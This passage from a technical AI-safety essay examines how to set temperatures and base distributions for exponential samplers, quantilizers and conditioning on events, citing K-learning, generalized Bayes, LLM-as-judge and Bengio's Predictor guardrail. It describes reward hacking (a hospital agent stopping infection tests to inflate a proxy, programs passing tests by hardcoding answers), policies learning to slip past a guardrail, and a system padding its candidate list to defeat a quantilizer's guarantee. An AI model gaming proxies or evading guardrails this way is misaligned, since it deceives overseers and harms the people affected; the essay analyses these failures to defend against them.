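The inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upward and because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. O'Donoghue's method, K-learning, chooses the τ that makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

τ* = argmin over τ of τ·log Σₐ E[exp(μₐ/τ)]

The method chooses action a with probability proportional to E[exp(μₐ/τ*)], where τ* is the temperature. If all the rewards become ten times as large, so does τ*, and the probabilities don't change.

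We can solve for τ* by hand when the beliefs about every action are independent normal distributions with the same mean and the same standard deviation s. The right-hand side is then the mean plus s²/(2τ) + τ·log A, which is smallest at τ = s/√(2·log A). With a thousand actions, this is 0.27·s. The temperature is proportional to the agent's uncertainty, so an agent with no uncertainty has a temperature of zero and maximizes.

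O'Donoghue also gives a fixed schedule. Suppose that the uncertainty about an action is at most σ before the agent has tried it and at most σ/√(n + 1) after n tries. The temperature in round t is then

τₜ = σ·√[A·(1 + log t)/(4t·log A)]

With σ = 1 and ten actions, the temperature is 1.04 in the first round, 0.25 in the hundredth and 0.03 in the ten-thousandth. With either the schedule or the optimal τ, the expected reward lost over n rounds, compared with always taking the best action, is at most

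2σ·√[n·A·log A·(1 + log n)]

For the same ten actions, this bound allows an average loss of 0.31 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.04 over a million. Every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times √(n·A) on some prior, so the bound is optimal apart from logarithmic factors. For problems in which actions also affect later situations, O'Donoghue's proof assumes that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, which fixes the range in advance. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) adapts the method so that a neural network can learn the policy directly, and again chooses the temperature to minimize regret.

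This is the clearest case so far of a temperature that follows from the problem. But the problem is how to explore efficiently, so K-learning favors actions whose value is uncertain. If one plan is known to be worth 1, and another has a normally distributed value with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, Thompson sampling chooses the uncertain plan half the time. K-learning sets τ to about 0.76 and chooses it 70% of the time. This preference for uncertain plans is unsuitable if the hospital wants to avoid surprises.

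The temperature also falls for the wrong reason when the proxy is flawed. Each month without testing would produce another excellent report, so the agent would become more certain that the exploit scores 10, and K-learning would lower the temperature. The uncertainty K-learning uses is about the proxy's average, and more data from the same proxy can't show that the proxy is wrong.

### Losses instead of likelihoods

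Statisticians face a similar problem when they replace a likelihood with a loss. In 2016, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker proposed a general way to update a prior when nobody has a trustworthy model of the data. It weights each hypothesis θ by

prior(θ)·exp(−w·L(θ))

where L(θ) is the total loss of θ on the data. This is an exponential sampler with the prior as its base distribution, −L as its reward and w as its inverse temperature. As Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, explain, the free w comes from the way the problem defines the right answer. The target is the θ with the lowest expected loss, and multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change which θ that is.

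Sometimes w describes measurement noise. Suppose we estimate a length θ from measurements x, each with loss (x − θ)². As a function of x, exp(−w·(x − θ)²) has the shape of a normal distribution with variance 1/(2w), whatever θ is, so choosing w means stating how noisy the measurements are. If their standard deviation is 0.5 centimeters, w is 2 per square centimeter, or 0.02 per square millimeter.

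*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) shows that, in general, the update is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if w times the loss is a negative log likelihood, apart from a term that depends only on the data. We can check this by adding up exp(−w·loss) over all possible data and seeing whether the total is the same for every θ, as it is in the length example. But if we estimate the noise level σ itself with a loss of y²/(2σ²), the total depends on σ, so no choice of w makes the result a posterior.

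In such cases, McAlinn and Takanashi call the result a decision posterior, which is a randomized decision rule rather than a set of beliefs. They derive the exponential form from assumptions about preferences, including the assumption that unrelated problems should have unrelated solutions. Their derivation does not determine w, just as Pitis's does not determine β, and they treat w as part of the decision that the analyst has to specify. They also note that someone who maximizes von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility over such rules would put all the probability on the best option. Any spread has to come from a further preference, such as a preference for staying close to the prior.

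### Choosing w from data

Several methods choose w from the data, each with a different goal. Grünwald and van Ommen developed SafeBayes to predict well when the model is misspecified. For each candidate w, it goes through the data in order, forming the posterior from the earlier observations and recording the log loss on the next one, averaged over parameters drawn from that posterior. It picks the w with the lowest total loss.

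Information matching sets w to give a reasonable amount of learning. Holmes and Walker choose w so that the expected change from prior to posterior equals the change an ordinary Bayesian would expect if the model were true. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker instead match the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the data at random and refits the model.

Coverage calibration, from Syring and Martin, aims for 95% intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. It draws many new datasets from the original one, with replacement, calculates a 95% interval from each, and counts how many of the intervals contain the original estimate. The method lowers w if fewer than 95% do, because the intervals are too narrow, and raises w if more do.

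The ideal w is easy to work out when the model is wrong in only one simple way. Suppose we estimate an average and assume the data have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2. Each observation then carries a quarter of the information we think it does, so w should be 1/4.

Wu and Martin compared the four methods on simulated data. For their most severe tests, the table gives the share of 95% intervals or regions that contained the right answer. In the first two columns, the noise was constant in the model but varied between 0.01 and 1 in the data, depending on one of the predictors. In the last two, the task was to find how much a patient has to improve on a medical measure before feeling better.

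| Method | Uneven noise, 100 observations | Uneven noise, 400 | Wrong curve, 400 | Loss instead of a curve, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage calibration | 98% (w = 0.54) | 95% | 24% | 96% |
| SafeBayes | 87% (w = 0.75) | 84% | 29% | 62% |
| Holmes and Walker | 80% (w = 0.94) | 81% | 23% | – |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 38% (w = 2.45) | 69% | 24% | – |

Coverage calibration did best with uneven noise, as expected of a method that adjusts coverage. The methods hardly differed when the misspecification was mild. With heavy-tailed noise, only the method of Lyddon and colleagues clearly fell short.

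All four methods failed when the model assumed the wrong curve, because the posterior was centered on the wrong threshold and w mainly changes a posterior's width. More data made the failure worse by shrinking the intervals around the wrong threshold. Replacing the curve with a loss that counts how often a threshold misclassifies patients helped. With this loss, coverage calibration set w to 0.23 on average and reached 96% coverage. SafeBayes set it to 0.97 on average, which made its intervals too narrow. The two information-matching methods need derivatives that this loss doesn't have.

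*Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (Tanaka, 2026) calibrates w, the weight on the loss, with only two model fits. With n observations, the posterior variance of a quantity is about A/(n·w), and the variance of its estimate between datasets is about B/n. The method sets w = A/B so that the two match. Multiplying the loss by ten divides A by ten and leaves B unchanged, so w also falls by a factor of ten and cancels the change in scale. Tanaka estimates both variances from a single set of posterior samples, then refits the model with the new w. In simulations, coverage was generally near 95% after these two fits, while coverage calibration typically needed between 1,000 and 10,000 fits.

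A and B differ for each quantity, so a single w generally can't correct them all. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) gives more weight to the directions in which the match matters most. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) instead shifts and stretches the posterior samples afterwards so that, with enough data, they have the right spread whatever w was.

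These methods work because we can measure an estimate's error by resampling the data and seeing how much the estimate moves. But resampling the reported cases behind the hospital's proxy score shows only how noisy the reports are, not whether they reflect real infections. To set β in a similar way, the hospital would have to compare its proxy scores with the true values.

### The best temperature for a faulty judge

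*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes a case where the reward's error is known. Developers often have one language model write several answers to a question and a second model, the judge, score them. The paper simplifies this by replacing the answers with numbers. A trained model produces k guesses, and the judge scores each one by minus its squared distance from the judge's own answer. An exponential sampler with temperature T then picks one guess.

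The main result is easiest to derive when there are very many guesses and they are right on average. Let s be the standard deviation of the guesses and e the distance between the judge's answer and the truth. The chosen guess then follows a normal distribution. Compared with a random guess, its average moves a fraction v of the way toward the judge's answer and its variance shrinks by the same fraction, where v = 2s²/(T + 2s²). Its expected squared error is therefore

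v²·e² + (1 − v)·s²

This is smallest at v = s²/(2e²), which corresponds to

T = 4e² − 2s²

If e², the square of the judge's error, is less than half of s², the best temperature T is zero. Otherwise T rises with e². The rewards in this model are squared distances, so T has the same units as the rewards.

| Judge's error | Best T | Squared error at best T | Always taking the judge's favorite | Random guess |
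|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5·s | 0 | 0.25·s² | 0.25·s² | s² |
| s | 2·s² | 0.75·s² | s² | s² |
| 2·s | 14·s² | 0.94·s² | 4·s² | s² |
| 5·s | 98·s² | 0.99·s² | 25·s² | s² |

Maximizing the judge's score works best when the judge is accurate, but the results are disastrous when its errors are large. The right temperature prevents this, but a bad judge still helps little. With an error of 5·s, the best sampler improves on a random guess by only 1%.

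Halder and Pehlevan also cover finite k and guesses that are wrong on average. Their high-temperature approximation for guesses that are right on average is T ≈ 4(1 − 2/k)(s² + e²). With e = 5·s and many guesses, it gives 104·s², where the exact value is 98·s². They find that a perfect judge isn't always best at a positive temperature, so the temperature and the reward have to be chosen together. For example, if the guesses average 10 too low and the sampler moves only halfway toward the judge, a judge whose answer is 10 too high brings the average exactly to the truth.

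Halder and Pehlevan then tested the idea on language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered grade-school math problems, and Mistral-7B-Instruct acted as the judge and scored the answers. As predicted, accuracy was highest at an intermediate temperature, and the best temperature fell when a more detailed prompt made the judge more reliable. They describe the agreement with their predictions as qualitative. They could measure accuracy at each temperature because the problems had known answers.

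### Errors in outputs nobody has tested

The hospital doesn't know the plans' true values. If a good plan is worth 1 and the exploit −1, as before, the average true value is highest at β ≈ 0.23, a temperature of about 4.3. If the plan that scores 10 were a real cure worth 10, the best temperature would be zero. The other 999 plans are the same in both cases, so the hospital couldn't learn which temperature is right by testing those plans, however much it tested them.

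Every method that sets the temperature from error can underestimate a judge's error on unusual outputs. The judge's average error on ordinary outputs can be small while its error on one unusual output is huge, and a sampler at a low temperature favors unusual outputs. The average is informative about an untested output only if we assume that the output resembles the tested ones or that no error can exceed some limit.

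The hospital can find the exploit with fewer checks by testing the plans its sampler proposes. With random draws from the base distribution, it would have to check about 3,000 plans for a 95% chance of finding the exploit. At β = 0.5, the exploit makes up 12% of the sampler's draws, so 25 checks would be enough. The hospital could run these checks before putting any plan into effect.

The hospital could also raise β in small steps. Raising β by δ multiplies any plan's probability by at most exp(δ·R), where R is the range of the scores. If the hospital checks 300 plans drawn at the current β and finds nothing harmful, it can be 95% confident that harmful plans have a total probability below 1%. With R = 10, raising β by 0.05 would multiply that probability by at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, which would keep it below 1.65%. The hospital could then check another 300 plans at the new β before going further.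 It would very probably find the exploit before β reached 0.3, where the sampler would choose it only about 2% of the time.

This procedure sets the temperature from evidence about the sampler's own outputs, and a change of units doesn't affect it as long as the steps are measured in fractions of the range. It requires a known limit on the range and people who can recognize a harmful plan. It also requires much more checking when the harm is severe. To be 95% confident that the probability of a catastrophe is below one in a million, the hospital would have to check about three million plans and find no catastrophic ones.

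## Replacing reward with the probability of an event

A sampler needs no temperature setting if its reward is the probability of a stated event. The hospital could estimate each plan's chance of cutting reported infections by at least a fifth within six months, instead of giving each plan a score.

### Conditioning on success

Let E be the event and let P(E | x) be the probability that it happens if the hospital carries out plan x. A proportional sampler with this probability as its reward draws x with probability

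b(x)·P(E | x) / P(E)

where P(E) is the average of P(E | x) under the base distribution b. This is Bayes' rule, with b as the prior and P(E | x) as the likelihood. The sampler therefore draws plans as if someone had picked one at random from b, carried it out and then told us only that E happened. With a good simulator, the hospital could do this literally. It would draw a plan, simulate it, keep it if E happens and otherwise start again, which takes 1/P(E) tries on average.

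A probability has fixed units and a fixed zero point. Doubling a 60% chance would give 120%, and adding ten points to every chance would give plans that can't succeed a 10% chance of success. Bayes' rule also fixes the exponent on P(E | x) at one. Squaring P(E | x) gives the probability that E happens in both of two independent trials, which is a different event.

Suppose reported infections fall by a fifth 5% of the time under each of the 900 plans that change nothing, 60% of the time under each of the 99 good plans, and 100% of the time under the one exploit, which is to stop testing. The total weights of the three groups are 45, 59.4 and 1, so the sampler picks a good plan 56% of the time and the exploit 0.95% of the time. If the hospital instead required that fall in each of two wards with independent results, these figures would rise to 92% and 2.6%. The added requirement makes the selection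 stronger, and the hospital can debate whether it wants that requirement without mentioning temperature.

The hospital could also ask for a fall in real infections instead of reported ones. If stopping the tests has a 1% chance of achieving that, the sampler picks it about once in ten thousand draws.

### How the event sets the strength of selection

Let B be any set of bad outputs. The probability that an output is bad and E happens can't exceed the probability that it is bad, so

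P(B | E) = P(B and E)/P(E) ≤ P(B)/P(E)

where every probability on the right is under the base distribution. If one plan in a thousand is bad and half of all plans succeed, at most one successful plan in 500 is bad.

The hospital can also define success by its original scores of 0, 1 and 10:

| Event | Base probability of the event | Bound on the exploit | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at least 0 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
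| Score at least 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Score at least 10 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

Conditioning on the event E that the score reaches a minimum keeps only the top of the ranking, so it gives the same result as a quantilizer with q = P(E). Switching to units one hundredth the size changes "at least 1" to "at least 100" but leaves the event unchanged.

Using a probability gives the temperature a natural value, but the choice of event still affects how strongly the sampler selects. Probability theory doesn't determine whether the hospital should ask for a score of 1 or 10. The bound is a reason to choose modest events that ordinary good plans often achieve, because a rare event lets the sampler move much further from the base distribution.

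### Events that a computer can check

For some tasks, a computer can check directly whether the event has happened, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate takes almost no effort in mathematics and program search. Methods that generate and score many candidates have therefore improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so a system would have to rely much more on estimated probabilities.

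Developers often give a reward of 1 for passing such a check and 0 for failing. The exponent then makes no difference, and conditioning just removes the failures. An exponential sampler approaches the same distribution as β grows, so with this kind of reward a very high β isn't dangerous in itself.

Conditioning on passing a check is risky because an output may pass without doing the task. Suppose 0.1% of the programs that a language model writes pass the tests only because they contain the expected answers. On an easy problem, where another 10% of programs are real solutions, conditioning on a pass gives a fake solution 1% of the time. On a hard problem, where only 0.01% are real solutions, it gives a fake one 91% of the time. The reward and the sampling rule are the same in both cases, but passing is about 90 times rarer on the hard problem, so the bound is about 90 times weaker.

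Proof checkers are much harder to fool because they verify every step. Even so, someone has to state the theorem correctly.

### Control as inference

When a task has only a reward, researchers sometimes invent an event to condition on. Levine (2018) explains this approach, called control as inference, in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Each step t has a yes-or-no variable Oₜ, called optimality, with

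P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

where sₜ is the situation, aₜ is the action and r is the reward. Levine concedes that this may at first seem "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" and justifies it by the result. If we assume that every step was optimal and apply Bayes' rule, a whole sequence τ of situations and actions has probability

P(τ | O) ∝ P(τ)·exp(Σ r)

because multiplying the exponentials adds up the rewards. This is an exponential sampler with β = 1. Its base distribution P(τ) describes what would happen if the agent chose its actions at random.

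The framework assumes a reward scale rather than deriving one, because β = 1 comes from the definition of optimality. If we had defined optimality with exp(2r) instead, β would be 2. Levine discusses adding an explicit temperature and observes that this makes the method no more general, because we can always multiply the reward by a constant instead.

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the rewards can't be positive, and Levine subtracts the maximum reward from each one to ensure this. The hospital's scores of 0, 1 and 10 become −10, −9 and 0. A good plan is then "optimal" with probability e⁻⁹, or 0.012%, and conditioning on optimality selects the exploit 95% of the time. If the hospital records the same results in units ten times larger, a good plan is "optimal" with probability e^−0.9, or 41%, and conditioning selects the exploit only 0.27% of the time. The probability of a real event could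 not depend on the hospital's choice of units.

Treating rewards as log probabilities also encourages risk-seeking. Suppose one action has a certain reward of −1, and another has an even chance of 0 or −100. Their probabilities of optimality are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and about 0.5, so conditioning on optimality favors the gamble, although its average reward is −50. Levine warns that such risk-seeking can have disastrous results. Holding the environment's transition probabilities fixed while choosing the policy corrects this, because the method then averages future values instead of their exponentials.

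If optimality were a real event, it would be correct to prefer a 50% chance of it to a 37% chance. The problem arises because a probability cannot be lower than zero, so a reward of −100 counts as hardly worse than −10.

Control as inference has still been productive because it lets researchers apply approximate inference methods to decision problems. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a related view from theoretical neuroscience, in which a goal is a probability distribution and both learning and acting minimize quantities based on surprise. Someone who writes a goal this way still has to decide how much more probable a better outcome should be than a worse one.

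### The real probability that an action is best

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) makes a different criticism. The "posterior" in control as inference is generally not closely related to the agent's own probability that an action is optimal, because the method ignores the agent's uncertainty about the rewards.

In the paper's example, an agent has N actions. The first always earns 1, and the second always earns either 2 or −2, with even odds on which. Each of the others earns slightly less than 1. The first and second actions therefore each have a 50% chance of being the best, and the others have no chance. But control as inference uses average rewards, and the second action's average is 0. With a thousand actions and β = 1, the agent chooses the second action only about once in 2,700 tries, and more than 99% of its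 choices are actions that cannot be the best. Raising β to 10 reduces the second action's chance of being chosen to about one in 22 million.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the methods by their expected total loss relative to an agent that knows the rewards. The loss was 1.5 for the ideal strategy, 2 for Thompson sampling and at most 2.2 for K-learning, however many actions there were. For soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm based on control as inference, the loss grew in proportion to N even at the best β. They also tested the methods on a grid where the agent must move right at every step to find the only large reward. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well on larger grids, but soft Q-learning did not.

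They acknowledge that algorithms based on control as inference can work extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty. A follow-up, *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023), uses the actual posterior probability of optimality and reports that earlier approximations to it can be arbitrarily poor.

For an uncertain agent, "this action is the best one" is a real event, and Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best. The criticism therefore supports conditioning on events, as long as their probabilities come from beliefs about the world and not from a formula applied to the reward.

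### Sampling compared with picking the highest probability

Once the hospital has a probability of success for each plan, it can sample plans in proportion to these probabilities or always pick the plan most likely to succeed. Neither method needs a temperature, but they behave very differently.

Suppose success means a real fall in infections, and the chance of success is 5% for each plan that changes nothing, 60% for each good plan and 1% for the exploit. Picking a plan with the highest probability always gives a good plan, which succeeds 60% of the time. The sampler succeeds only 36% of the time, even though it conditions on success. It often picks plans that change nothing, because there are 900 of them and some would succeed by luck, but each still has only a 5% chance of success when the hospital carries it out.

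Sampling is much safer than picking the plan with the highest estimate when an estimate is badly wrong. If the hospital mistakenly gives the exploit a 99% chance of success, picking the top plan selects the exploit every time, while the sampler selects it 0.94% of the time. Since no estimate can exceed 1, the density-ratio bound for proportional samplers limits the probability of a bad plan to P(B)/m, however wrong the estimates are, where m is the average estimate under the base distribution P.

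This protection weakens for ambitious goals. Suppose every plan really has a one-in-a-million chance of success, but the hospital mistakenly estimates a 1% chance for one of the thousand plans. The sampler would then choose that plan 91% of the time.

Bengio and colleagues measure the Predictor's accuracy by the absolute difference between its estimate and the posterior probability. This suits thresholds, such as a guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 5% risk of harm, because an error of one percentage point hardly affects them. A sampler that conditions on a rare event needs accurate ratios between small probabilities, which is harder to achieve, since the same error can be larger than the probabilities themselves.

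The estimates also have to describe the effects of carrying out a plan. Hospitals that close wards may have high infection rates because they close wards during severe outbreaks. A system that learned only this correlation would underestimate how well closing a ward works. The Predictor can in principle avoid this mistake, because its causal models let it answer questions about interventions.

### Conditioning on success again and again

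Developers may train a model on its own successful outputs, then use the trained model as the base distribution for another round. After k rounds, each output's weight is b(x)·P(E | x)^k. As with a KL penalty, the effects of the rounds accumulate, so repeated conditioning reintroduces a variable exponent, which a single round fixes at one.

When the hospital conditions on a fall in reported infections, with chances of 5%, 60% and 100%, the exploit gradually takes over:

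| Rounds | Good plans | Exploit | Chance that reported infections fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 1 | 56% | 0.95% | 37% |
| 2 | 92% | 2.6% | 58% |
| 5 | 89% | 11% | 65% |
| 10 | 37% | 63% | 85% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Developers who look only at the last column would see steady improvement. If the output alone determines whether E happens, as with a proof that a checker accepts, a second round changes nothing because every output left after the first round already passes.

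Repeating the process is worthwhile when a task has several steps. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) gives the example of a mountain race. A forest path always leads to a slow finish, which wins 75% of the time. A ridge path leads to a fork, where one way guarantees a win and the other ends in a chasm. If the runner chooses at random, the ridge wins only 50% of the time, so an agent that conditions each choice on winning takes the ridge 40% of the time. But the same conditioning makes the agent choose the right way whenever it reaches the fork, so the ridge would always win.

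The agent's first choice is wrong because it is based on the assumption that later choices will be random. Training the agent on its own behavior corrects this assumption. The agent takes the ridge 47% of the time after the second round and 54% after the third.

Karwowski and Douglas prove that the expected return never falls from one round to the next. If the original model gives every action some probability, the process converges to an optimal policy. When actions have predictable effects, k rounds are exactly equivalent to multiplying the inverse temperature by k, but this equivalence can fail when the environment is random. The same procedure therefore produces both competence over several steps and strong optimization of the stated event, so developers who want only the competence have to decide when to stop.

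### An agent built from the Predictor

In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio proposed building an agent by using the Predictor to estimate the probability that an action will achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. These probabilities could guide the agent's choices, and they would have a fixed scale because the Predictor is meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior.

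The interview supports two ways of choosing an action. Bengio describes learning the conditional probabilities of actions given the goals, which suggests conditioning on success and sampling from the result. He also talks about finding the action that maximizes the probability of achieving a goal. In the hospital example, the first method would choose one badly overestimated plan less than 1% of the time, while the second would choose it every time.

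Bengio recognizes that a capable policy trained separately from its guardrail could cause this kind of failure by learning to propose actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe, much as people find prompts that bypass a chatbot's restrictions. He considers the fully adversarial case hopeless, because no guardrail is perfect, and proposes two protections. The Predictor would estimate how far to trust each answer, so that the system could reject actions whose risk it can't estimate reliably. Developers would also train the policy and guardrail together as one neural network, and avoid optimizing the policy heavily where the guardrail is uncertain.

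Joint training seems promising because the developers would control both the agent and the guardrail. But it depends on recognizing where the guardrail is unreliable, and the most dangerous errors are those the system makes confidently. Bengio says that the formal guarantees don't rely on the uncertainty estimates and that the same kind of mathematics extends to the agent. The theorem he and his colleagues published in July 2026 covers only the Predictor, and their paper leaves the safety of agents built on it out of scope. In the interview, Bengio only outlines joint training and doesn't give a training objective or a proof.

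The guardrail is better specified. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, but it estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause serious harm, so the system withholds it. The full rule calculates how much the release would raise the log odds of harm and compares that increase with a chosen limit. If the risk without the release were 1%, the increase would be about 3.7 nats.

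*AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar check that also accounts for an action's benefits and the uncertainty of the predictions. Such a rule determines which actions to block, but the system still needs a way to choose among the permitted ones. LawZero says that any agency should come from explicit code that people can audit, and suggests that later posts will give more detail.

A threshold would be necessary even with perfect probabilities, because the probability of achieving both goals counts a harmful outcome the same as a harmless failure. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of achieving the user's goal and an independent 5% chance of killing patients, while another has a 60% chance of achieving the goal and no risk of killing patients. The first plan has an 85.5% chance of achieving the goal without killing patients, so both sampling and maximizing favor it. A guardrail that limits the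 probability of deaths to 1% would block it. Bengio calls the choice of this limit a normative decision for society.

Flaws in the definition of the safety goal would also matter more in an agent. Bengio and colleagues write that defining harm well enough to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They argue that an imperfect definition is enough for the Predictor because only the guardrail and their analysis use it. An agent that chooses actions by the probability of a safety goal would optimize that definition directly, so it would favor actions that satisfy the wording, including those that cause harms the wording leaves out.

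## The base distribution as the remaining free choice

Quantilizers, divergence budgets and conditioning on an event all work without a reward scale, but each needs a base distribution b, and the choice of b can be as arbitrary as the choice of reward units. Limiting every plan to ten times its probability under b keeps a plan rare only if it is very rare under b. If b gives the hospital's exploit a probability of 0.1%, the limit is 1%, but if b gives it 5%, the limit is 50%.

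### Exchanging the base for the reward

Suppose we replace the base distribution b of an exponential sampler with another one, b′. As long as b gives every relevant output some probability,

b′(x)·exp(β·u(x)) = b(x)·exp(β·[u(x) + (1/β)·log(b′(x)/b(x))])

Changing the base from b to b′ is equivalent to adding (1/β)·log(b′(x)/b(x)) to each reward. Making the exploit ten times as likely in the base, relative to the other plans, has the same effect as raising its reward by 2.3 points at β = 1 or 23 points at β = 0.1. For a proportional sampler, changing the base is equivalent to multiplying each reward by b′(x)/b(x).

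Pitis gives a version of the independence axiom that allows for a base distribution in this way. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell how much of the odds between two actions came from the base and how much from the reward. A developer could keep u and β fixed and still get any distribution p by setting b(x) proportional to p(x)·exp(−β·u(x)).

A quantilizer uses only ranks, so we can't rewrite its base as part of the score. The base still determines which plans make up the top tenth. When some actions become unavailable, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh restrict the base distribution to the remaining ones and rescale it so that its probabilities sum to one. If the hospital deletes the 900 plans that change nothing, which looks harmless, the exploit becomes one plan in a hundred. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then keeps ten plans and stops the testing 10% of the time instead of 1%.

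### Ten descriptions of one plan

A uniform distribution is less neutral than it seems, because it depends on what counts as one option. In Pitis's example, ten of eleven equally good responses are paraphrases of each other. Together they get 91% of the probability, and the one distinct answer gets 9%. If we counted the paraphrases as a single response, each meaning would get 50%. Changing β doesn't affect these probabilities, because all the rewards are equal.

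Economists call this the red-bus, blue-bus problem. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. If the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, and the commuter doesn't care about color, each of the three options gets a third, so repainting the buses cuts driving from 50% to 33%.

The nested logit model, which Daniel McFadden published in 1978, deals with this by grouping similar options. It samples a group with inverse temperature μ, then an option within that group with inverse temperature β. Ten paraphrases worth q each give their group a value of q + (ln 10)/β, so the odds of the paraphrases against the distinct answer are 10^(μ/β) to 1. The paraphrases' total probability is the original 91% when μ = β, falls to 76% when μ is half of β, and approaches 50% as μ/β approaches zero. The designer must choose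 the groups and both temperatures.

Duplicates matter more when one of the options is harmful. Suppose the hospital's list describes the exploit in ten nearly identical ways, such as "pause testing" and "suspend swabs", which brings the list to 1,009 entries. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the top 100.9 entries, and ten of them now stop the testing.

| List of plans | Quantilizer, q = 0.1: good plans | Quantilizer, q = 0.1: exploit | Best-of-10: exploit | Exponential, β = 0.1: exploit |
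|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.27% |
| Exploit described in ten ways | 90% | 9.9% | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| Each plan that changes nothing described in ten ways | 11% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.03% |

The quantilizer's guarantee holds in every row. In the second row, the exploit's base probability is 0.99%, and the quantilizer multiplies it by ten, which the guarantee allows. A system that both wrote and ranked the list could therefore defeat the guarantee's purpose by writing thousands of variations of a dangerous plan to raise its base probability. Drawing the list from a source that the system doesn't control prevents this, though that source may also contain duplicates.

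Duplicates can bias GFlowNets. When a network builds a molecule atom by atom, attaching a new atom to either of two symmetric positions gives the same molecule, but ordinary training treats these as two different results. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) gives a case where three such actions make the flow three times too large. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) showed that the bias is systematic. Building atom by atom makes symmetric molecules too rare, while building from larger fragments favors symmetric fragments. In one standard dataset, more than half of the molecules have more than one symmetry and 18% have at least four. Kim, Lee and Oh apply the identity above by rescaling the reward of each finished molecule by its number of symmetries, rather than changing how the network counts its actions.

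Chemists can make this correction exact because they agree on when two molecular graphs are the same, but nobody has an equally exact test for whether two hospital plans are the same.

The number of options also matters in decisions with several steps. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, describe an agent that can either finish at once or move to a state with n further actions, for the same total reward. With an entropy bonus and no discounting, it finishes at once with probability 1/(n + 1), which is again 9% when n = 10. Their correction divides the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there, which makes the probability 1/3 for every n. In their test on a grid, an ordinary agent took extremely long to reach its goal once the grid had more than six dimensions, while the corrected agent stayed close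 to the shortest path. The correction wouldn't help with Pitis's paraphrases, because all eleven are options in the same decision and have equal values, so the temperature doesn't affect their probabilities.

### Coordinates for continuous actions

With continuous actions, what counts as "uniform" also depends on the coordinates. Suppose a hospital can give any dose of a drug from 1 to 100 milligrams, the proxy score rises with the dose, and doses above 90 milligrams are toxic. Pharmacologists use both linear and logarithmic scales for doses. If b is uniform over milligrams, the top tenth runs from about 90.1 to 100 milligrams, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always gives a toxic dose. If b is uniform over the logarithm of the dose, the top tenth runs from 63 to 100 milligrams, and the quantilizer gives a toxic dose 23% of the time.

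Entropy changes with the coordinates too. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which depends on the unit of length. Suppose a robot can move a lever by up to 5 millimeters in either direction. The maximum entropy of its policy is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats in millimeters and ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6 nats in meters. The rule from Haarnoja and colleagues sets the entropy target to −1 for any one-dimensional action, which the robot can meet in millimeters but not in meters. When no policy can meet the target, automatic tuning raises the temperature without limit, as Mohammadpour and colleagues point out.

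Even at a fixed temperature, the units of an action can matter. Switching an acceleration from meters per second squared to feet per minute squared multiplies the numbers by about 11,800, which adds 9.4 nats to the entropy of every policy. This constant cancels in a single decision, but over many steps it favors longer episodes, as a constant added to every reward does.

KL divergence avoids the problem because a change of coordinates multiplies the densities p and b by the same factor, which cancels in p/b. But it requires a choice of b. An entropy bonus leaves this choice implicit, since it amounts to using a uniform b in whatever coordinates the programmer picked. Pitis notes that soft actor-critic does this.

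### Human behavior, a pretrained model or a safe policy

A base distribution is less arbitrary if it describes something real. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely safe. It then asks where "trusted" distributions come from. There are three common candidates for the source.

The first is human behavior, which Carey used. People avoid many harms that nobody would think to write into a reward function, and a quantilizer inherits most of that caution. But it gets no guidance about actions that people never take. Carey proves that if a strategy gives any probability to such an action, some hidden cost consistent with the demonstrations makes the strategy's expected result arbitrarily bad. The base distribution also reflects only the particular people recorded. For the hopping robot, Carey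 and one student volunteer recorded 3,835 demonstrations in about four hours.

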